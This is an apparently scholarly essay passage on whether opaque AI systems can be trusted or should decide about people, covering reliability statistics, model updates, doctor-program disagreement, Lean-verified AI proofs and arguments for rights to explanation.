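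The second type is scientific practice, meaning how well the program incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field. Durán shows why this is needed with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It did very well on a standard measure of accuracy. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán objects that the program had no connection to anything known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions, not on the shape of a mouth. We could also object, on London's grounds, that the network had been tested only on sorting these two sets of photographs, not on telling whether a stranger is a criminal.

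Durán's third type is social, and covers debate, replication and testing by other people. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis treatment. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The original researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory work supported their belief in the drug. Durán also places the pneumonia program here. Its statistics were accurate, but doctors assumed that its predictions were based on everyone receiving the same level of care.

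Durán concedes that he has no rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict, as they did over radical mastectomy. Surgeons who favoured the operation had a theory and the agreement of their colleagues, which would count in their favour under the second and third types, but trials showed that the theory was wrong. Durán describes fit with scientific knowledge as necessary, but he also allows that we could be justified in believing a program built with no medical theory once clinical trials had confirmed its suggestions. Like the aspirin case, this implies that good tests should usually outweigh the other indicators.

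### Overall accuracy and the single case

Even a program with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the people it flags, for the same reason that the program guessing sexual orientation from photographs would mostly flag straight men. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people in a town for a disease that 2 per cent of them have. It flags 90 per cent of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those who don't (its specificity).

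| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive output | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Negative output | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 people, so its accuracy is about 95 per cent. But only 180 of the 670 people with a positive output have the disease, which is about 27 per cent. The general formula is

P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

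where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. With these figures, it gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 0.27.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because nearly everyone is healthy. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be 98 per cent accurate but would find no cases.

This is a problem for any theory on which we should believe the outputs of a reliable process, because we have to decide what the process is. Reading this program's outputs yields true beliefs 95 per cent of the time, but reading only its positive outputs yields false ones 73 per cent of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that we can describe more broadly or more narrowly, and the descriptions can differ in reliability.

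For medical tests, the practical answer is to use the narrowest description that fits the patient and for which there are enough records. A patient with a positive output should ask how often positive outputs are right, ideally among people like them. At 27 per cent, the output is still useful because it has raised the probability of disease from 2 per cent. That is a good reason for a second test but not for surgery.

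There is also a question about where the process ends. A patient usually receives a diagnosis from a doctor who has looked at the program's output, and the doctor may have overruled it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore assess the doctor and the program together. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if this joint process is reliable. One sign that it is reliable is complementarity, which means that

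error of the team < min(error of the human alone, error of the AI alone)

This measure is relative, so a bad doctor and a bad program can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A very reliable team can also fail, because no team can beat a program that never makes a mistake.

In practice, teams of people and AI seldom pass this test. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people with AI help often did better than people alone. On average, however, they did not do better than the stronger of the two working alone, and on prediction tasks they did significantly worse. A hospital that tests only the program therefore does not yet know how far to trust the diagnoses its doctors make with it.

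### When the patients or the program change

Unlike aspirin, which stays the same substance from year to year, a program may change after researchers have tested it, and so may the people it is used on.

Hatherley describes several ways the data can change. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different diseases. A celebrity may announce that they have a rare condition, and more people may then ask doctors about it. If most of these extra patients are healthy, a smaller share of the screening program's positive outputs will be right, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A fall in prevalence from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, for example, lowers that share from 27 per cent to about 8 per cent.

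Durán gives IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of a program that may be reliable only locally. He reports that it succeeded in the United States, although journalists found some of the claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The local doctors might have been wrong, but a hospital in either country had no good reason to rely on the American results.

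Retraining the program on newer data, the obvious response, creates what Hatherley calls update opacity. Experts can't say why the current version gives one output for a case when the previous version gave another. Suppose two patients with the same symptoms and history come to a clinic a month apart, and the program gives them different diagnoses because its developers updated it in between. Two such patients could also get different diagnoses on the same day at hospitals that retrain their copies separately. New data can make a program worse for some groups, so the doctor can't assume that the later diagnosis is better.

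Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a program, and an update can make this knowledge out of date. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the accuracy of people working with a program can drop sharply after an update and recover only as they learn its new habits. Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

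Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but both are right in only 70. Then C = 70/80 = 0.875. The update produces five more correct outputs overall, but it introduces ten errors in cases where doctors had learned to trust the program. A developer could choose updates with a higher C, though this would mean rejecting some that are more accurate overall.

Post hoc explanations don't solve the problem, because each describes only one version of a program. Hatherley considers explanations that compare two versions, but these would be approximations too. The reliabilist replies that every new version should be tested before anyone uses it. This works when updates are occasional. But if a program learns continuously from new patients, the version researchers tested may no longer exist by the time they publish the results.

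Hatherley argues that testing is not enough, even when updates are occasional, because doctors who misjudge an improved program can make worse decisions. This is a good reason to test doctors and the program together after each update, but it doesn't show that a new output is unjustified merely because nobody can explain the change. Human experts also change their minds, though Hatherley answers that we can ask them why. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems if, as London points out, people often make up their reasons afterwards.

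### When a reliable machine and a reliable expert disagree

Suppose a doctor who has examined a patient recommends one treatment, and a program with a good record recommends another. The doctor can't question the program about its reasons. Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable.

A calculation shows how far this advice is sound. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses. The program is right in 90 per cent of cases and the doctor in 80 per cent, and the mistakes of one are independent of the mistakes of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

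P(program right, doctor wrong) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

P(program wrong, doctor right) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

So the program and the doctor disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and in those cases the program is right with probability 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. Following the program is still the better choice, but anyone who treats its answer as 90 per cent certain after learning that the doctor disagrees is overconfident.

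Mistakes are rarely independent in real life, since hard cases are hard for everybody. With two possible diagnoses, there is a formula that doesn't need this assumption:

P(program right | they disagree) = ½ + (A_program − A_doctor) / (2d)

where each A is an overall accuracy and d is the share of cases in which they disagree. With accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, d must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the answer lies between two-thirds and one. The more accurate of the two is always right in more than half of their disagreements.

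This holds only on average over the cases that went into the accuracies. Hatherley points out that we can compare a doctor and a program across the whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease, and get different answers. Here is an invented example:

| | 900 adults | 100 children | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 828 (92%) | 70 (70%) | 898 (89.8%) |
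| Doctor right | 765 (85%) | 90 (90%) | 855 (85.5%) |

The program is more reliable overall, but when the patient is a child we should follow the doctor. We could then ask about children with asthma, or girls with asthma, but we would soon have too few past patients to judge by. Hatherley adds that when critics examined claims that programs outperform experts, they usually found the claims exaggerated or misleading. He concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements.

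Hospitals often lack the evidence that the theory calls for, but they could collect it by recording every disagreement with the program and how it turned out. They also don't have to decide immediately which judgment to follow. When the program is wrong in nearly a third of disagreements, a disagreement is a good reason to order another test, if time allows and one exists.

### Outputs that people can check

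We can sometimes justify an output without asking how reliable the program is. If a program outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that it is right. The multiplication justifies the output even if the program found the numbers by guessing and is wrong about every other number.

A reader can usually follow each step of a mathematical proof, and doing so gives them grounds for believing the theorem, however the mathematician thought of the proof. This isn't possible when a proof is too long for anyone to follow. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could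 go through them by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changes the idea of a proof. He held that people should be able to survey a proof, and that this one had a gap that only a kind of experiment, running the computer, had filled. He imagined a Martian mathematician named Simon, a genius who at first published ordinary proofs but later reported that he had verified some proofs too long to write down. The other Martians trusted him so much that they accepted these new theorems because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, but is more respectable because there is evidence from engineering and physics that the computer does what it is supposed to.

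Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument can be a proof even if they can't survey it. This seems right, and it doesn't refute Tymoczko's other point. If we can't check the steps ourselves, our grounds for believing the theorem include the reliability of whatever did check them. In Durán and Formanek's terms, the proof is opaque to us, but we are still justified in accepting it.

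Mathematicians have since made the checking much more trustworthy. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Georges Gonthier used one to check the whole four-colour proof in 2005. The core of a proof assistant can be small enough for experts to read, and it applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the proof. So a program as opaque as Simon can be used to find a proof, provided that the program used to check it is transparent.

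OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) announced attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company released solutions to ten other problems along with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

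In a much larger release on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

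Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Reports conflict about who found the problems. Infobae, following *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the issues in an internal audit.

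Readers had had only one day to check, so three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish that the failure rate is very low. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. For these, readers have to follow the argument themselves or depend on the model's general reliability, as a doctor does with a machine's diagnosis.

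With a Lean proof, too, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because Lean establishes only that the statement follows from the formal definitions. This check usually takes far less reading than the proof, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a paper claims that every number above 10 has some property, but the formal version covers only numbers above 100. Lean will accept a correct proof of the formal version even if the paper's claim is false.

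Something similar happened with OpenAI's announced solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September, the company published a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean version often places stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the corresponding results in the paper. Lean's acceptance of the formal proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

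If Hansen is right, the theorem is justified, but the paper doesn't faithfully explain why. Anyone who reads the paper to learn how the problem was solved may be studying an argument that nobody has verified. Readability is also a problem. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians want to understand proofs partly so they can use the ideas elsewhere, and a certificate of correctness doesn't help with that.

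On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results, some of which outsiders can check far more fully than others. OpenAI says one result refutes a long-standing assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. It published the proof with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will still examine it, two of whom helped formulate the assumption in 1999. Another result concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding this 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

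For now, everyone outside the committee is in the position of the Martians who heard that Simon had verified a theorem, and can judge the claim only by the model's record. That record is incomplete, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

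## Why do some hold that opaque systems should not decide about people?

The Martians who accept a theorem on Simon's word may believe something false, but they haven't harmed anyone else. A school that dismisses a teacher because of a program's score harms the teacher, who may object even if the score was accurate. Critics who want to keep opaque programs out of such decisions can therefore grant that a well-tested program is usually right. They have at least four arguments, which would justify different prohibitions.

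### People need explanations to plan and to defend themselves

In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools, where only 8 per cent of eighth-graders performed at grade level in mathematics. It introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain the decision. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

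*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) compares such cases to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. The police arrest K. without telling him the charge, and the state kills him a year later. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the rules, because he didn't know them. He also could not prove his innocence, because he never learned what he was supposed to have done.

K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adapting one's conduct to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities depend on one another. For example, spending years qualifying for a job makes sense only if one can expect to get a mistaken rejection corrected.

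She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept. She argues that informed self-advocacy is an important enough interest in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid because the hierarchies can coerce them or control goods such as jobs. People at the top of a hierarchy can abuse their power, and they often know too little about the people below them to make fair rules.

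She defends a right to two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation describes how the rules led to a decision, and a normative explanation gives the reasons that justify those rules. She also wants experts to explain, free of charge, what drives a system's decisions across the population. A bank could therefore keep an opaque program if it could say which rules the program in effect applies and why they are good rules, but it would have to give up a program whose behaviour even experts could not describe as rules. The same requirements would apply to paper bureaucracies, which can be as hard to understand as algorithms.

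Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them, since a right must be worth the burden it places on others. She first considers how much an explanation would have to contain. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it refused the loan because of a lack of long-term loan history. This may be enough for someone who plans to apply again, but someone who wants to know whether the refusal was fair also needs to know why loan history counts. It might count as a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely because it goes with being well off.

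Taylor sees three difficulties in meeting this demand. With a complex program, nobody may be able to find out what made the difference. A program also has no reasons of its own to give. Finally, companies that had to disclose their reasons in this much detail would face far more scrutiny than bank managers ever did. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it reached its decisions.

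The comparison with the cloud is a weak objection to Vredenburgh, because she asks the institution for its reasons. Taylor answers that institutions often hide their reasons too, but a law could end that secrecy. A more serious problem is that nobody at the bank chose most of the rules that a trained program applies. If asked why loan history counts, the bank may be able to say only that it helps predict repayment.

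Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives. Suppose an audit finds that 3 per cent of a bank's refusals are mistaken. An applicant whose credit file lists a stranger's defaults is in that 3 per cent, but can't learn that from the audit. Such an audit is also hard to carry out, because a bank doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to lend to some of them to find out.

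### The public must be able to check how power is used

*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases people have no such right. Even if that is correct, institutions might still have a duty to explain themselves to the public as a whole, and Lazar (2024) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that they do.

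Lazar defines power as some people's ability to shape the lives of others who can't do the same to them. Software concentrates this power. American courts, for example, use a commercial program called COMPAS to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. The head of the company behind COMPAS can influence these decisions in many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, no individual could have had that influence without going through legislatures or courts.

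Lazar asks whether power serves good ends, whether the powerful follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to exercise that power. A wise and kindly dictator uses power for good ends, but people still have good reason to overthrow him. In a democracy, officials get their right to govern from the public. Lazar infers that the public must be able to tell whether officials are using their power properly, and he calls this the publicity requirement.

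Lazar illustrates the point with a town that wants 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Since you can't find out whether this person is a constable, Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it appointed them in secret.

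Officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, so they don't have to send one with every decision. But they must be able to produce one on demand that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. It will often describe the system as a whole, and should cover which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. It should also show whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether the system relies on features relevant to the question.

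Lazar cites the failure of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of notices demanding the repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had used a rule for averaging people's income that it should not have used. The rule was simple, so the case is a stronger argument for disclosure than for a ban on complex models. Under Lazar's argument, governments, and companies that govern people in a similar way, would be forbidden to make high-stakes decisions with systems whose rules, evidence and authority they can't show to the public. They would not have to give a full technical account of a model. The argument applies more clearly to a welfare office than to a bank, since it is less obvious that a bank governs the people it turns down.

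Alex John London, who defends relying on tested accuracy, objects that most of us would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. None of this holds for pre-trial detention. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicted another arrest, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right.

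This is a good reply, but a harder objection remains. An institution might satisfy the public by publishing a system's aims, its error rates for different groups and the record of appeals against it, without being able to explain any of its outputs. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, discusses such proposals and grants that they would let people protest against a whole system. They would not help someone challenge the reasoning behind one decision. They may be nearly enough for Lazar's purposes, because his main concern is whole systems.

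Lazar would probably answer that a community also needs to know why its officials act as they do. He imagines someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and happens to do very well. This person is less in charge of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is a little unfair because a tested program does well for a reason. But it illustrates how we can give up control to a process even when its results are good.

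### Decision-makers owe people proper consideration

A manager who throws away a job application unread has wronged the applicant, even if the applicant was unqualified and never finds out. Neither of the previous arguments quite accounts for this, because the applicant may have no use for an explanation and the public may have no stake in the decision.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. These duties are partly epistemic and partly practical. We can think of the epistemic part as finding out the relevant facts about a person and weighing them with care, and of the practical part as letting those facts settle the decision. A parole board that follows an opaque program acts on a prisoner's details without considering them. Even if the prisoner's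 good conduct is in the file, the board can't tell whether it affected the score, or whether the score depended on something that should not count.

This argument would forbid decision-makers who owe such duties from simply adopting an output they don't understand. It stops short of banning opaque systems, because Grant and colleagues hold that automated systems violate the duties only sometimes. They treat a violation as a weighty reason against using an opaque system, which leaves room for stronger reasons in favor of using one.

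The best objection is that people can consider someone properly while using a tool they don't understand. A doctor who orders a blood test is not neglecting the patient, even if the doctor has forgotten the chemistry. The parole board could say that it looked for the most accurate forecast available because it took the prisoner's case seriously. Careful attention from a prejudiced board might serve the prisoner much worse than such a forecast.

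The reply depends on what is being decided. A blood test provides one fact, which the doctor weighs with everything else. A parole board can use a forecast of reoffending in the same way if its members treat it as one fact among others. But if the score determines whether the prisoner goes home, nobody has asked whether this person deserves release, which is a different question from how likely people with a similar file are to offend.

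### Simple models may do just as well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should avoid these disputes by using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions.

Part of her case is that post hoc explanations can misrepresent the black box. Peters (2022) gives an example in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. In some prison records, age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. A program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation given is age. Because of the correlation, this explanation predicts the program's outputs fairly well, so a user could easily believe it.

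The other part is that we often lose little or no accuracy by using a simple model. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules learned from records in a Florida county. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in the following cases:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. When many different models fit the data about equally well, as with the bank that trained 100 programs, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

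Later comparisons partly support Rudin. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. These findings undermine the assumption that an institution must always choose between accuracy and explainability, but they don't show that a simple model will match a complex one on every task. Rudin's example uses a few facts already recorded in a table, such as age and number of offences. Scans and ordinary text don't come sorted into such facts, and neural networks are usually the most accurate programs for analysing this kind of material.

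If Rudin is right, no one should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when a readable one does as well. In practice, a developer who wanted to sell a court a black box would first have to look for a simpler model and show that it was worse. This seems reasonable, because the search is a small burden compared with years of wrongful detentions.

The strongest objection applies when no readable program is as accurate as the opaque one. Choosing the readable program then means missing some diagnoses, as London warns, and many patients would not want to accept that for the sake of a model they will never read.

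Readable rules can also be bad. The Florida list treats a young man differently from a young woman with the same record, which many people would think unfair. But we can at least see this and argue about it.

The philosopher Scott Robbins has a different worry about explainable systems. To judge whether an explanation cites good reasons, we must already know which reasons are good, and if we know that, we could write the rules ourselves and do without machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that we can often recognise good reasons without being able to list them in advance. Most of us can tell whether someone is driving well, and for good reasons, but could not write a complete set of rules for driving.

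### Human decisions are opaque too

All four arguments seem to require more of machines than we require of people. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues make this charge in detail, and in the passages that Peters discusses, they point out that hunches and personal impressions drive many human choices, and that people are often wrong about their own motives and hide this by making up plausible reasons afterwards. We don't expect a judge to describe what went on in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that programs should meet the same standard as people, and that giving the main reasons for a decision is enough of an explanation.

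An experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues supports the claim about motives. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

The face-choice finding shows that a sincere and sensible reason can have nothing to do with what the person actually did. Such a reason is plausible but not faithful, which is also a common complaint about post hoc explanations of programs. Choosing a face is quick and unimportant, however, so the finding doesn't show that a judge who has spent a week on a sentence is equally mistaken about the reasons for it.

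Peters replies that giving a reason for a past decision also commits the speaker to acting on that reason in future. If a recruiter says that she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires a person with even less, her colleagues will criticise her, so she has an incentive to stick to the reason she gave. Later experiments found a similar effect. When people chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people who received false feedback about their political opinions often adopted the opinions attributed to them. The change lasted at least a week, especially in those who had given reasons for it.

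A program that produces explanations has no such effect on the black box it describes. If the black box uses ethnicity and the explanation wrongly lists age instead, the black box will keep using ethnicity until somebody notices.

This difference is real, but it helps future applicants more than the one who is asking. A recruiter who invents a reason today may apply it consistently next month, but the person she rejected today still has a false explanation. Peters also notes that others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and he infers that people's reasons are usually reliable. That is weak evidence, because most applicants can't compare their own case with others. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a program's, and he knows of no experiment comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

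A second reply is that we can question people. An applicant can ask a loan officer whether a new job would make a difference, point out that the defaults belong to somebody else, and ask a manager to review the file. Lazar notes that institutions can explain much of what they do without examining anybody's private motives. They can say which procedure an official followed, what evidence the official used, and whether the official had the authority to decide. He adds that institutions could in principle answer the same questions about algorithmic decisions.

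People can have reasons for using something even if they can't explain how it works. Buijsman observes that the doctors who prescribed aspirin without knowing its mechanism could still say why they were prescribing it, for instance because it had helped patients with similar symptoms.

The last reply concerns the pattern of mistakes. Suppose that three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants, and that their loan officers make mistakes independently. A good applicant who tries all three will meet with three refusals only once in a thousand times:

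0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three banks buy the same program and give it the same data, they will refuse the same people. One good applicant in ten will then be unable to borrow from any of them. The total number of wrongful refusals stays the same, but they all fall on the same applicants.

Real loan officers don't err independently, because they may share a prejudice against the same sort of customer. When one program makes the same mistake everywhere, a single correction can fix it, whereas retraining a thousand officers is slow. Uniform error is still a reason to demand more of a program that many institutions share than of one official. Defenders of equal treatment can accept this by saying that the standard should rise with the number of people affected, whoever or whatever decides. We expect a supreme court, for example, to publish its reasons, and its rulings also bind millions.

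So the charge of a double standard succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a program's computation but accepts a few sentences from a judge. It is much weaker against Vredenburgh and Lazar, who ask both programs and human bureaucracies for rules, reasons and evidence.

### Explaining the decision instead of the tool

Buijsman proposes that an institution must be able to explain its decision, but not necessarily every tool that helped it to decide. He supports this with procedural arguments, including Vredenburgh's and Lazar's, that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, run their own lives and hold power to account. He also gives an argument from outcomes, meant to persuade those who care only about accuracy.

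The outcome argument starts from the fact that institutions usually have a person make the final decision, and that person may misuse even an accurate program. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a program that was 86 per cent accurate. This was largely because they kept to their first answer in most disagreements with the program. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a program that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, because they put in less effort. Buijsman accepts that current explanation methods do little to help, but he hopes that better ones would, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task did.

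In the meantime, he recommends keeping the program's output at a distance from the final decision. He describes three systems that do this:

| Task | What the program does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Doctors interpret the tests and make the diagnosis |
| Screening for breast cancer | Reads each scan separately and can refer a patient for more tests | One radiologist also reads each scan, and either of the two can refer |
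| Insurance claims | Approves claims with a high score | An employee examines all other claims without the program's help |

In each case, someone can explain the decision that matters without mentioning the program. A doctor can point to the test results, and an insurance employee can say why a claim failed. Nobody has to explain an approved claim, because the customer has no complaint.

The same arrangement would work for the bank. The program could approve the safest applicants, and a loan officer could decide on the rest without seeing the program's scores. Rejected applicants would then get the officer's reasons and could argue with them. But the officer might be less accurate than the program, so the bank would have to check whether it was rejecting more people who would have repaid.

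The program still influences decisions under these designs. If the program never suggests the test that would have revealed an unusual infection, the doctor can explain every test the patient had but not why that one was missing. The insurance employee may suspect the claims on the desk because the program didn't approve them. Sending a claim to the slow queue is also a decision. If the program sends most claims from one neighbourhood there, its residents wait longer for their money and nobody can tell them why.

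None of the arguments supports a ban on every opaque system that affects people. Rudin's comes closest, but it covers only high-stakes uses where a readable model is as accurate. The argument from consideration supports a ban on letting a score settle a person's case without anyone weighing the facts. It also counts against having an official sign whatever the program recommends, because the official has not considered the case. Vredenburgh and Lazar support a duty to explain, which an institution can meet while using an opaque tool for assistance. For them, a ban follows only where the institution relies on the tool so heavily that it cannot explain its decisions.

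Detention before trial is the clearest case for not letting an opaque program decide, because all the arguments there support that conclusion. The defendant can't opt out, the state is using its power over a citizen, and a judge owes the defendant a proper hearing. A short list of rules has predicted arrests about as well as a secret commercial program. The usual defence of opaque systems, that we can test them, is also weakest here, since the court will never learn what the people it detained would have done if released.

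## How can the same opacity support both deference and prohibition?

A hospital that tells its doctors to follow an opaque diagnosis over their own and a court that refuses to let an opaque score send anyone to jail can both start from the fact that nobody can explain the output. They reach opposite conclusions because each adds further premises. Written out, the argument for deference is:

1. We cannot explain this output.
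2. On cases like this one, the system is right more often than we are.
3. If we cannot explain an output, and the system is right more often than we are, we have no good grounds for overruling it.
4. Therefore, we should accept the output in place of our own judgement.

There are two common arguments for prohibition. One is about what institutions owe people:

1. We cannot explain this output.
2. An institution that acts on an output it cannot explain is deciding without reasons.
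3. No institution may subject a person to a decision without reasons.
4. Therefore, no institution may decide about a person by acting on this output.

The other is about mistakes:

1. We cannot explain this output.
2. Systems whose outputs nobody can explain fail unpredictably.
3. Systems that fail unpredictably should not make important decisions.
4. Therefore, this system should not make important decisions.

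### What the added premises do

Nobody can explain in detail why a tossed coin came down heads, but we don't defer to coins. No doctor would let one choose a treatment, because coins have no record of choosing well. Nobody can explain exactly why a trained spam filter moved an advertisement to the junk folder either, but few people want to prohibit spam filters, because the advertiser isn't owed an explanation and a mistake does little harm.

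In the argument for deference, opacity prevents us from checking the system's steps for a mistake, but we can catch mistakes in other ways. An applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's defaults has good grounds for asking the bank to overrule the score, even if the program's record is far better than any loan officer's. A doctor may know something that the program never received, such as what the patient said a minute ago. So we sometimes have grounds for overruling an output even when the system has a better record than we do.

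The weak step in the argument about what institutions owe people is the claim that acting on an unexplained output means deciding without reasons. This is true only where the output alone settles the matter. A doctor who can cite the result of a later test, for example, has a reason for the decision. The argument's other premise, that nobody may face a decision made without reasons, is a moral one, and testing could not refute it. Defenders of a right to explanation accept it for at least some institutions.

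The argument about mistakes depends on what "unpredictably" means. Nobody can predict which patients a well-tested program will misdiagnose, but its error rate may be steady for years, and the same is true of a good doctor. The real worry is that the program will meet conditions its testers never tried and start to fail far more often. That is an empirical claim, more plausible for some systems than for others.

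Opacity alone is evidence neither that an output is right nor that it is wrong. When we learn that an output is opaque, we should update the odds that it is right as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(opaque | right) / P(opaque | wrong)

If a program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the odds that a given output is right are 19 to 1. All 1,000 outputs are opaque, so the probability that an output is opaque is 1 whether it is right or wrong, and learning that it is opaque leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

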